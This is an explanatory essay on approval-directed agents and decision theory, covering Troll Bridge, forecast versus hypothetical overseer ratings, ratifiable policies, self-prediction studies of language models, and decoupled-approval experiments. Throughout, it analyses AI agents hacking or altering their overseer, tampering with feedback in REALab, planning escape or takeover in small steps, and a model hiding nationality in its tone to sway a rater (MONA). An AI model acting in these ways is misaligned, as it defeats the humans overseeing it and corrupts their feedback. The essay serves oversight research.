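Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule can itself lead to a bad choice. An agent can cross a bridge, worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through a stream, worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The agent follows a chicken rule based on probabilities. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability zero to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

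Let T be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that T has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, so it gave crossing an expected value of −10. The stream was worth 0.
3. It therefore didn't cross for the sake of expected value. It must have crossed because it had given crossing a probability of zero.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
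5. Therefore, if T has a proof, T is true. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof.

The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it takes the stream. Caution doesn't explain this choice, because the argument works just as well if the explosion lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.000001. A sensible agent would accept a small chance of losing that much for a likely gain of 10. Making the agent break ties by crossing doesn't help, since the troll can punish that too.

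Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski reports, without proving it, that an agent using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, might cross safely for a long time before finding the proof against crossing and stopping. The result doesn't apply to an agent that learns only by trial and error. A troll could punish such an agent's random crossings, but the agent would still cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing were high enough.

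Some readers didn't think the refusal was irrational. One commented that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove that, so it's better not to cross. The reply compared this with refusing to consider a chess move because only a madman would play it. A player has to work out where a move leads before he can know it's mad. Otherwise he may avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because he avoids it. The same commenter didn't claim that such cases are common and was more interested in which theory of counterfactuals is right.

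Demski calls the result a catch-22 because agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, while agents with it can fail the Troll Bridge problem. He considers spurious proofs much more common than Troll Bridge cases. All his examples depend on some form of the rule.

A human Hugh could help Arthur across. Suppose Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, the stream 0.5 and an explosion 0. He thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that Arthur's logic is unsound and the bridge will blow up, so he rates crossing 0.999. Arthur crosses because Hugh approves, and doesn't need exploration or the chicken rule. An automated overseer could apply the chicken rule by giving the top rating to any action it had proved Arthur wouldn't take. But then a troll could punish Arthur for crossing because of such a rating, and the same argument would apply to the overseer.

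### What would a different choice mean?

CDT avoids these proofs by treating the action as set by something outside the agent's program. Taylor points out that this always gives a defined answer and that CDT takes the 10. But if the agent's program always takes the 10, a world in which it takes the 5 violates a physical law, and that violation could have other effects. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls CDT an "easy" way to pass Troll Bridge, where "CDT" means any decision theory with some notion of counterfactuals, physical or logical.

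Arthur's use of hypothetical ratings works in much the same way. V(a) takes the action as an input and doesn't depend on what Arthur's program will actually output. Approval direction therefore still uses counterfactuals about actions, which come from the definition of V and from Hugh's judgement.

There is no generally accepted theory that Hugh could use for the harder cases. Scott Garrabrant once conjectured that the length of proofs could identify real consequences. Roughly, if the proof that an action leads to some result is much shorter than any proof that it doesn't, that result is what would really happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which one action pays 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action pays 5. An agent that follows the chicken rule can prove that the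 first action pays 0 but not that it pays 10, so the conjecture picks the wrong result. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* discusses functional decision theory, a newer rival to CDT and EDT. It requires a theory of conditionals with impossible "if" parts, and its developers admit that they lack a satisfactory one.

One alternative Taylor considers in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this view, an agent has several possible actions only because it doesn't yet know which one it will take. Taylor accepts that such an agent may become certain too early that it will take a particular action, and then take it because of that certainty, as in the five-and-ten problem.

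Taylor prefers to say that if an agent had acted differently, it would have had different source code. A proof that its present code outputs 5 then implies nothing about a world in which it takes the 10, because its code would be different in that world. She argues that this makes the chicken rule unnecessary, though she doesn't regard the theory as fully worked out.

A critic in the discussion asked how different that other world would be. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. A version of the agent that would still go right might belong to a very unusual world, perhaps one where going right usually pays 100. The agent might then go right for no good reason. The reply was that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to get the most money choosing the worse option with its code unchanged.

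Hugh faces the same choice when he rates an action that Arthur won't take. He can imagine the Arthur he knows taking it, which may be logically impossible, or he can imagine a different Arthur, whose other behaviour he then has to guess. Hugh would give the same rating either way if the action is taking a banknote, but his ratings can differ greatly if the action is the first step of a long plan.

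## What if the rating depends on what the agent expects itself to do?

With forecast ratings, Arthur's beliefs about its own choice can decide which action looks best, as they did in the jazz example.

A reader of Christiano's 2014 essay raised a more worrying case. Suppose an argument would give anyone who saw it alien values and make them rate Arthur highly. The reader thought Arthur would show this argument to whoever was about to give the next rating, as AIXI would even if it cared only about its next reward.

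Christiano replied by reducing the case to two actions. NULL does nothing, and HACK alters Hugh, the person who enters the ratings. Suppose the ratings are as follows:

| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Hugh | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Altered Hugh | 0 | 1 |

With hypothetical ratings, Arthur uses only the top row and chooses NULL. With earned ratings, it hacks, because it compares the 0.6 it would get for doing nothing with the 1 it would get from the altered Hugh. Christiano said AIXI would make the same comparison.

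With forecast ratings, Arthur needs a probability *p* that it will hack:

- forecast rating of NULL = (1 − p) × 0.6 + p × 0 = 0.6 − 0.6p
- forecast rating of HACK = (1 − p) × 0.4 + p × 1 = 0.4 + 0.6p

HACK has the higher rating whenever *p* is above 1/6. Christiano conceded that, in general, if the altered Hugh prefers HACK, Arthur hacks if and only if it thinks hacking is likely enough.

The formula in Christiano's comment has its weights swapped. It multiplies the unaltered Hugh's ratings by the probability of hacking and the altered Hugh's by the probability of not hacking. With these numbers, Arthur would then hack only if *p* were below 5/6, which contradicts Christiano's conclusion. The correct comparison is between (1 − p)N + pN′ and (1 − p)H + pH′, where N and H are the unaltered Hugh's ratings of NULL and HACK, and N′ and H′ are the altered Hugh's.

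| Arthur's probability of hacking | Forecast rating of NULL | Forecast rating of HACK | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | NULL |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | NULL |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | HACK |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | HACK |

A self-prediction is consistent if it is still true after Arthur has taken it into account and chosen. "I will hack" and "I won't hack" are both consistent here. If Arthur is sure it will hack, it does, and its prediction comes true, so checking the accuracy of Arthur's self-predictions would not reveal the fault. Predicting a hack with a probability of exactly 1/6 is also consistent if Arthur then hacks one time in six, but a slightly higher or lower estimate makes it favor one action.

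Christiano didn't know which prediction a real agent would arrive at. He thought "lower-level parts of the agent" would settle this. Arthur could pick the prediction that leads to the highest rating, but that would be a bad rule, because expecting to hack leads to a rating of 1 and expecting not to hack leads to only 0.6.

Hugh can make hacking less likely by disapproving of it more strongly. If he rates NULL 1 and HACK 0, Arthur hacks only if *p* is above 1/2. Hugh can't raise the threshold further, because ratings can't go below 0 or above 1, and the altered Hugh rates HACK 1 and NULL 0. "I will hack" therefore remains a consistent prediction however strongly the real Hugh disapproves.

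### Christiano's defences

Christiano gave an example in which forecast ratings do remove the incentive to manipulate Hugh. Action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he would normally rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6, but would rate them at 0.7 and 0.8 after Arthur takes X. An agent that uses earned ratings takes X, because X would earn 0.7 and Y would earn 0.6. With forecast ratings, Y is rated 0.1 higher than X whatever Arthur expects to do, so Arthur takes Y.

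This works because X makes Hugh more generous without changing which action he prefers, whereas HACK reverses his preference. Arthur's self-prediction stops mattering only if Hugh would rank the two actions the same way before and after the manipulation, so the example covers manipulation that makes Hugh more generous but not manipulation that changes his ranking.

Another of Christiano's defences is to give Arthur only a few actions, each too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. Suppose HACK succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves Hugh as he was. The altered Hugh's ratings then have weight *pq* instead of *p*, and HACK looks better only if *pq* is above 1/6. If *q* is 0.1, even an Arthur that is certain it will try to hack gives NULL 0.54 and HACK 0.46, so it doesn't try. "I won't hack" is then the only consistent prediction, which is a bigger improvement than raising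 the threshold.

But small actions don't help much if someone can rate them long afterwards. The reader described an action that cuts the connection to the rating terminal, after which Arthur takes as long as it needs to reach the terminal and give that action the top rating. Similarly, if a takeover needs 100 small steps and Arthur expects to complete them, it expects the first step to eventually be rated 1, so it takes that step. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur might predict its own escape, expect its later self to enter ratings that favour escaping, and act on those ratings. Closing the ratings for each step before the next one begins would prevent this.

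Christiano put more weight on small actions and on a further defence, hypothetical ratings. With these ratings, NULL scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4, for every value of *p*. Using them requires matching data, which training methods such as decoupled approval aim to provide. In decoupled approval, people rate an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes.

This defence covers only the action under consideration. If Arthur altered Hugh yesterday, the altered Hugh gives today's hypothetical ratings. Hugh may also have expectations about Arthur before Arthur acts, and his ratings can depend on them.

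### An overseer who marks down what he expects

Suppose Arthur guards a warehouse with two gates and can watch only one each night. Hugh thinks thieves can predict Arthur as well as he can, so he rates watching the gate he expects Arthur to choose at 0.3 and watching the other at 0.7. Hugh knows Arthur well enough that his expectations match Arthur's own.

If Arthur expects to watch the north gate, the south gate has the higher rating, so Arthur watches the south gate. If it expects to watch the south gate, it watches the north. Neither definite prediction is consistent. Let *p* now be the probability that Arthur watches the north gate:

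- rating of north = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p
- rating of south = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

These are equal only when *p* is 1/2. Asking Hugh in advance makes no difference, because he already has his expectation by then.

Equal ratings don't by themselves make Arthur choose each gate half the time. If its program breaks ties in favour of the north gate, it will always watch the north gate, and the prediction of 1/2 will be false. Arthur needs a coin to flip or something like a reflective oracle, which randomises its answer when a definite answer would make itself false.

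Hugh can't always make a definite prediction either. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't decide at random. For example, if Hugh's ratings reveal which gate he expects Arthur to watch, an Arthur that never randomises can still make the prediction wrong by watching the other gate.

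Philosophers know this structure from Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicted you would be. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and lets Death predict the probabilities with which you choose. If you stay with probability *p*, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 10*p*. Multiplying these values by 0.04 and adding 0.3 gives Hugh's ratings of the two gates, so Arthur faces the same problem with less at stake.

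Decision theorists call a decision ratifiable if the act it selects still looks best assuming you have made that decision. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to policies, which give a probability to each available action. A policy is "strongly ratifiable" if every action it gives a nonzero probability has the highest expected value, given that the agent follows that policy. For an Arthur that uses forecast ratings, this is the same as having a consistent self-prediction.

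Death in Damascus has one strongly ratifiable policy, which is to choose each city half the time. The choice between NULL and HACK has three: never hack, always hack, or hack one time in six. This second problem resembles a game in which two players who follow the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, and so is always choosing *b*, even though it yields half as much. The remaining ratifiable policy is to choose *a* one time in three.

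A ratifiable policy can also be worse than an unratifiable one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 if full and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, but only always two-boxing is ratifiable, because also taking the transparent box adds 5 whatever the policy is. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable.

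### What learning agents settle on

Bell and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary learning programs face such problems. They focused on value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of how much reward each action leads to and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their setting, rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its actions.

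For example, a trial of self-driving cars might have each car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may do better. But if the cars are always careful and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut in front of them. Careful driving would then be slower than in the trial and lose some of its safety benefit.

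Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy is strongly ratifiable, provided that the program's estimates become accurate and it ends up taking the actions with the highest estimates. If some other action were better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the program would change its policy. If the program stops exploring, they could prove only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good, a condition that any single action repeated forever meets.

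They also proved that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a program may never settle on one. An "ε-greedy" program takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except on a shrinking share of trials when it picks at random. It can't settle in Death in Damascus, because it never gives the two cities equal probabilities.

A "softmax" program gradually shifts its probabilities towards actions with higher estimates, so it can learn to mix actions. The researchers tested one on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two times in three, and the program reliably learned it if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax programs move away from the only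 ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it, and proved that such a program almost surely never settles.

At the warehouse, an ε-greedy Arthur that learned from Hugh's ratings would keep changing its favourite gate. With NULL and HACK, it could instead settle on the wrong action, depending on how its training begins. Suppose Hugh recovers after each round and rates both actions every time, as Christiano's design requires. If Arthur starts by choosing at random, it hacks in about half the early rounds. NULL's ratings then average 0.3 and HACK's average 0.7, so Arthur keeps hacking. If it hacks in only one of the first ten rounds, the averages are 0.54 and 0.46, and it learns to choose NULL. Random exploration, which helped with the five-and-ten problem, can therefore teach Arthur to hack.

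If Hugh rates only the action that Arthur takes, Arthur instead learns the rating each action receives when it is taken. Those ratings average 1 for HACK and 0.6 for NULL, so Arthur learns to hack regardless of how training begins.

### Can an agent predict a choice while making it?

Forecast ratings require Arthur to assign a probability to each action while it is still deciding. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can do this, a view that Isaac Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, people who are deciding don't give any option a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, they don't give their options probabilities at all. An agent that follows the chicken rule fits the weak version, but forecast ratings make sense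 only if the strong version is false.

Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong version using bets. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which that person would bet on it. Suppose you slightly prefer B to A, but would do A for a gain of more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and returns 15 if you do A would gain you 5, so you take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 has the same odds but would gain you only 2, so you decline it. Your decision depends on how much you would gain, not on the odds, so we can't infer a probability for A from your bets.

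Rabinowicz objects that this argument assumes you are certain you would do A after taking the bet, and even the weak version rules out that certainty. He accepts that being offered a bet on your own action can change how likely you are to do it, but he concludes that betting is a poor way to measure such probabilities, not that you don't have them.

Levi also used bets to argue that if you gave probabilities to your options, you would have to give zero to every option you considered irrational. But an option you are certain you won't take isn't a real option, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Rabinowicz replied that Levi's proof shows only that you would be willing to take an option and bet on it together, which doesn't mean you would be willing to place the bet by itself. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes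 and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Levi rejected this criticism in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

Spohn also argued, more simply, that these probabilities are useless, because you choose what you like most however likely you were to choose it. Rabinowicz answers that you may have had good evidence about your choice a moment before you began to deliberate, and there is no reason to discard it unless it does harm. It may even help, for example by letting you spend less time on options you are unlikely to take. These probabilities also explain why people might waver in Death in Damascus. The more you lean towards staying, the more likely it seems that Death is in Damascus, which makes Aleppo more attractive. Leaning towards Aleppo then makes Damascus more attractive for the same reason.

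Self-prediction does harm in the choice between NULL and HACK, since Arthur may hack only because it expects to. This is a reason to build an agent whose choices don't depend on predictions about itself, but it doesn't show that a program can't make such predictions. A program can store 0.7 as the probability of its next action, whether or not anyone would call that number a belief.

Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, find a valid core in Levi's thesis but attribute some of the dispute to terms such as "credence" (degree of belief). Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own actions.

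*Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that predicting and deciding differ, even though both give you a view of your own future. A prediction rests on evidence, while a decision rests on your reasons for acting. In its example, neuroscientists who control your thoughts through a chip in your brain tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. Forecast ratings blur this distinction, because evidence that Arthur will hack also becomes Arthur's reason to hack.

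### How well do language models predict themselves?

If a designer built Arthur from a language model, its forecast ratings would depend on how well the model could predict its own behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much models know about themselves beyond what an outsider could learn by watching them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour.

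*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, which is that a model predicts other models better the more similar they are to it, and it is most similar to itself. The paper also describes a test in which models predicted only slightly better than chance which of two equally applicable rules they would use to make a decision. This is discouraging for an agent like Arthur, which may have two self-predictions that fit its situation equally well.

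*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models that had no special training in self-prediction. It compared their answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this and other work and concludes that the evidence for privileged self-knowledge is mixed.

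In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published *Strangers to Themselves*, a larger test of twelve model configurations from six laboratories. They measured how often each model did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied with the situation. They then asked the models to predict these rates. When a model saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, with 0.35.

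Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of how it tends to behave across situations hardly improved. Arthur would need to predict its next response to estimate whether it is about to hack. If people can enter ratings long afterwards, it would also need to predict its behaviour over many later steps, which is closer to the ability that hardly improved.

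Blandfort and Pawar also found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. They call this a fixed-point problem, because the training fully succeeds only if the trained model still behaves as its training data describe. Gemma-4-31B changed little and nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Llama changed about five times as much, so its predictions partly described the model it had been before. This differs from Arthur's problem, since these models changed because of training and not because they reasoned from a prediction. But it means that a designer can't assume a measurement of how often Arthur hacks will still be correct after Arthur is trained on it.

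The models' predictions about themselves were also flattering. When a high rate was harmful, they put their own rate about 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general. This bias could happen to protect Hugh. If Arthur thought a typical AI system had a 25% chance of hacking but put its own chance at 10%, its estimate would be below the threshold of 1/6 and it would choose NULL. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models get their picture of themselves largely from text about AI assistants. If so, whether Arthur hacked could depend on what people had written about machines like it.

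## Does asking the overseer at random settle the hypothetical?

A hypothetical rating is hard to learn because normally nobody gives it. One practical solution is to ask Hugh to rate a few randomly chosen actions, and to train Arthur as if any action might be one of them. "What would Hugh say?" is then a question that Hugh sometimes answers, and his answers provide data.

Christiano's coin, which sends a small share of decisions to a person, works this way. Arbital's essay on it explains that each consultation gives the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. If Arthur, the predictor, can't tell how the coin will land, predicting what Hugh, the overseer, would say if consulted is the same as predicting his answer given heads, which is an ordinary conditional prediction. The chance of heads can't shrink to zero, because Hugh might forget what he was supposed to do if he were consulted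 too rarely, and because a weak predictor needs examples of his answers.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* restates the idea in standard machine learning terms. Engineers normally label some examples, train a system on them, and then use it on cases that may differ from them. With random asking, any decision the system makes in use may be selected as a training example, and the selection happens after the system has decided. If the system can't predict the selection, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well elsewhere, which Christiano called a formal guarantee.

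Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure with two learning programs, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the other 1%, B may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action. If B does, Hugh scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from as many other approval-directed agents as he likes. The system then discards the proposal and asks A for a new one. Only scored cases count as labelled training data, so A learns to propose what would score well if Hugh scored it. This is close to the definition of a hypothetical rating, since Hugh rates the action without the system taking it.

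Conditioning on a challenge from B can bias A's estimate in a way that conditioning on a coin flip would not. Suppose B challenges a certain action mainly when it notices a danger that A has missed. A then learns about the action mostly from cases where it is dangerous, and expects a lower rating than Hugh would usually give.

### Asking about a different action

In Christiano's procedure, the system has to wait for Hugh's answer before it acts. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) looked for a way to let the overseer answer later. In their paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. It takes one and asks the overseer about the other, and his answer changes only the probability of choosing the action he judged. With ordinary "coupled" feedback, the program asks about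 the action it takes.

Their proofs assume that tampering is "additive" and "query-independent". An action may lead to a state in which scores are off by some amount, but that amount must be the same whichever action the overseer is judging. A button that adds 10 to every score fits. Some assumption is necessary because no method can learn from arbitrarily corrupted feedback. If tampering replaced every score with the same constant, for example, the scores would carry no information. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the overseer's true approval is accurate and already accounts for long-term consequences.

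Their first algorithm uses policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the feedback it gets. Write π(k) for the probability of action *k*, δ(k) for the overseer's true approval of it, and *c* for the amount that tampering adds. The average adjustment is:

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

Here ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to change the program's parameters to make *k* more likely. The last term splits into two factors because *c* depends only on the action taken, which the program drew independently of *k*. The second factor is zero:

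E[∇ log π(k)] = Σ π(k) × ∇π(k) / π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇ 1 = 0

Giving every action the same bonus can't make them all more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The bonus adds noise to individual adjustments, but on average it doesn't make the tampering action more likely.

One of the paper's examples has two actions. The overseer rates the good action 1 and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score arrives. If the agent tampers half the time, the average scores are:

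| Feedback | Good action | Tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled | 6 | 5 |

With coupled feedback, the whole bonus goes to the tampering action. With decoupled feedback, both actions get an average bonus of 5, so the good action stays ahead by 1. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, decoupled feedback would give the good action a score of 10 and the tampering action a score of 9.

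Independent draws at each step aren't always enough. The team's second algorithm keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually picks the highest. Its simplest form often learned to tamper in the two-action example, because the agent's policy changes over time and affects both draws. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time on half of its days and 10% of the time on the others. On the first kind of day, the good action scores 10 and tampering scores 9. On the second, the good action scores 2 and tampering scores 1. Most questions about tampering come on the high-scoring days, while most questions about the good action come on the low-scoring days, so tampering averages 8.2 overall and the good action only 2.8.

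Uesato and colleagues corrected this by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. With the correction, the good action had the higher estimate more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The same was true in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled feedback.

### The 2020 experiments

The researchers also used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is stored in physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes a score, and the agent can push or throw them. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that opened a door to a large apple worth 10. A neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards served as the overseer, with no added penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than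 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, score estimates | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, score estimates | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with secure feedback gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. Coupled approval, which already optimises one step at a time, achieved most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Those agents tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed a further 12 to 14 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues believe REALab doesn't strictly satisfy their assumption about corruption, so decoupling helped somewhat beyond the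 cases their proofs cover. But they ran most methods only twice.

In a second REALab task, with a simulated overseer that had learned to avoid tampering, every approval-trained agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, whether or not its feedback was decoupled. The difference between coupled and decoupled agents was clearest in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the overseer's own reward in all of them, while the coupled agent did so in 35%.

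### An altered overseer with different preferences

The proofs don't cover tampering that changes which action Hugh prefers. Let *p* be the probability that Arthur hacks Hugh at this step, V(k) the unaltered Hugh's rating of action *k*, and V′(k) the altered Hugh's. The program draws *k* independently of the action it takes, so the average feedback on *k* is:

(1 − p) × V(k) + p × V′(k)

Uesato and colleagues don't write out this mixture, but it follows from their method. The mixture is the forecast rating of *k*, so decoupled approval trains Arthur on forecast ratings, although it is meant to recover what an unaltered Hugh would say.

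In the earlier choice between NULL and HACK, training with independent questions therefore favours HACK only when *p* is above 1/6, whereas coupled feedback favours it even when *p* is small. Independent questions remove the direct reward for hacking, but what Arthur learns still depends on how often it already hacks.

Uesato and colleagues describe "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on questions about those same actions, and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupled approval would still work if the agent rarely took such actions, but leave the proof to others.

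The mixture supports this if Hugh recovers after each step. If he doesn't, the weight on his altered ratings is the chance that Arthur has hacked him at least once so far. If Arthur hacks him on only 1% of steps, that chance passes the 1/6 threshold after 19 steps.

One Hugh may also oversee many Arthurs, and drawing one Arthur's question independently of its action doesn't protect him from the others. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a similar problem with prediction systems run by different groups. Each group hides its own system's prediction while collecting the true answer, so the prediction can't influence the answer. But people can still see the other groups' predictions, and the systems may learn to make manipulative predictions from one another's effects. The comment suggests that the groups could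 avoid this by using the same random draw. For many Arthurs, that would mean pausing all of them whenever Hugh reviews one.

### Actions that Hugh rarely hears about

If the coin comes up heads 0.001% of the time, Arthur makes about 100,000 decisions for each one that Hugh reviews. If Arthur makes a million decisions a day and one in a million is disastrous, there is about one disaster a day, but Hugh reviews a disaster only about every 274 years. Even if he reviewed 1% of decisions, he would see one only about every 100 days. The labelled cases are still a fair sample of what Arthur does, but they can easily include no disasters.

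Christiano answers that a good predictor needs few direct examples. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can expect the speaker to object to any plan that involves dropping them. This is convincing for boxes, but less so for an unfamiliar action whose danger Hugh has never mentioned.

If Arthur never proposes an action, there is no chance that Hugh will review it, so its rating given his review is undefined. The coin ensures that Hugh sometimes answers a question, but not that he answers one about every action. A designer can fix this by also asking Hugh about actions that Arthur wouldn't take. Uesato and colleagues' score-estimating algorithm does this. Its chance of taking a random action falls towards zero, but its chance of asking about one never falls below a fixed minimum.

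Asking Hugh about random actions is safer than the random exploration proposed for the five-and-ten problem, because nobody has to carry out the dangerous action. But it works best when there are few actions. If Arthur's actions are messages or computer programs, nearly all random ones are nonsense, and Hugh could answer questions for years without being asked about the action that matters.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a different approach that wouldn't rely on samples. It wants to use the learned algorithm itself, such as a neural network's weights, to estimate how likely the system is to fail catastrophically, and then train the system to lower that estimate. In principle, this could work without an example of the failure, but it needs estimation methods that ARC is still trying to develop.

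### Showing an action and taking it

Decoupling separates the action Hugh judges from the action Arthur takes, but the description Hugh reads can still sway him. If reading about action *k* changes his rating by m(k), the change depends on which action he is asked about, so it doesn't cancel as the constant bonus did. Training then favours actions whose descriptions sway Hugh in their favour.

Christiano's procedure has the same weakness, though Arbital notes that Hugh can recover from some attacks. If A tries to deceive him, for example, B or another assistant may expose the deception. He can't recover from others, such as a threat against him or an attack that makes his computer register approval before he can consult B. Trial runs can reveal weaknesses for Hugh to repair, but some attacks can't be allowed to succeed even a few times.

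Christiano once proposed screening A's and B's output with a slightly less intelligent program. He dropped the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the screening program, and wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

A recent problem in training language models from human feedback has a similar cause. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this training can reinforce undesired behaviour, such as promoting a brand, when the behaviour tends to accompany high-quality answers. This can happen without poisoned data, and without the model knowing it is in training. Choosing the questions independently wouldn't remove the correlation between the behaviour and quality, because that correlation is in the answers people judge.

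Hugh also has less information when he judges an action that nobody has taken. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupled feedback may be harder to give, because the overseer has to work out consequences he doesn't observe. Their simulated overseer avoided this difficulty because it had already learned the task.

Showing Hugh the results would help him, but it can bring back the incentive to manipulate them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the method Lindner described, including a version they call "conceptually related to decoupled approval". A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision.

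To rate each rewrite, the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as approval. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When another language model rated the rewrites without seeing the results, the trained model didn't learn to use nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. They add that the agent would still have a reason to make its present action look better than it is.

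So Hugh has to imagine the results, which depend partly on what Arthur does next. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect how well the agent would do after the action if it followed its current policy. The overseer would then have to keep revising his ratings as the agent learned, which they think people may find unnatural.

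## Can the agent and the overseer model each other?

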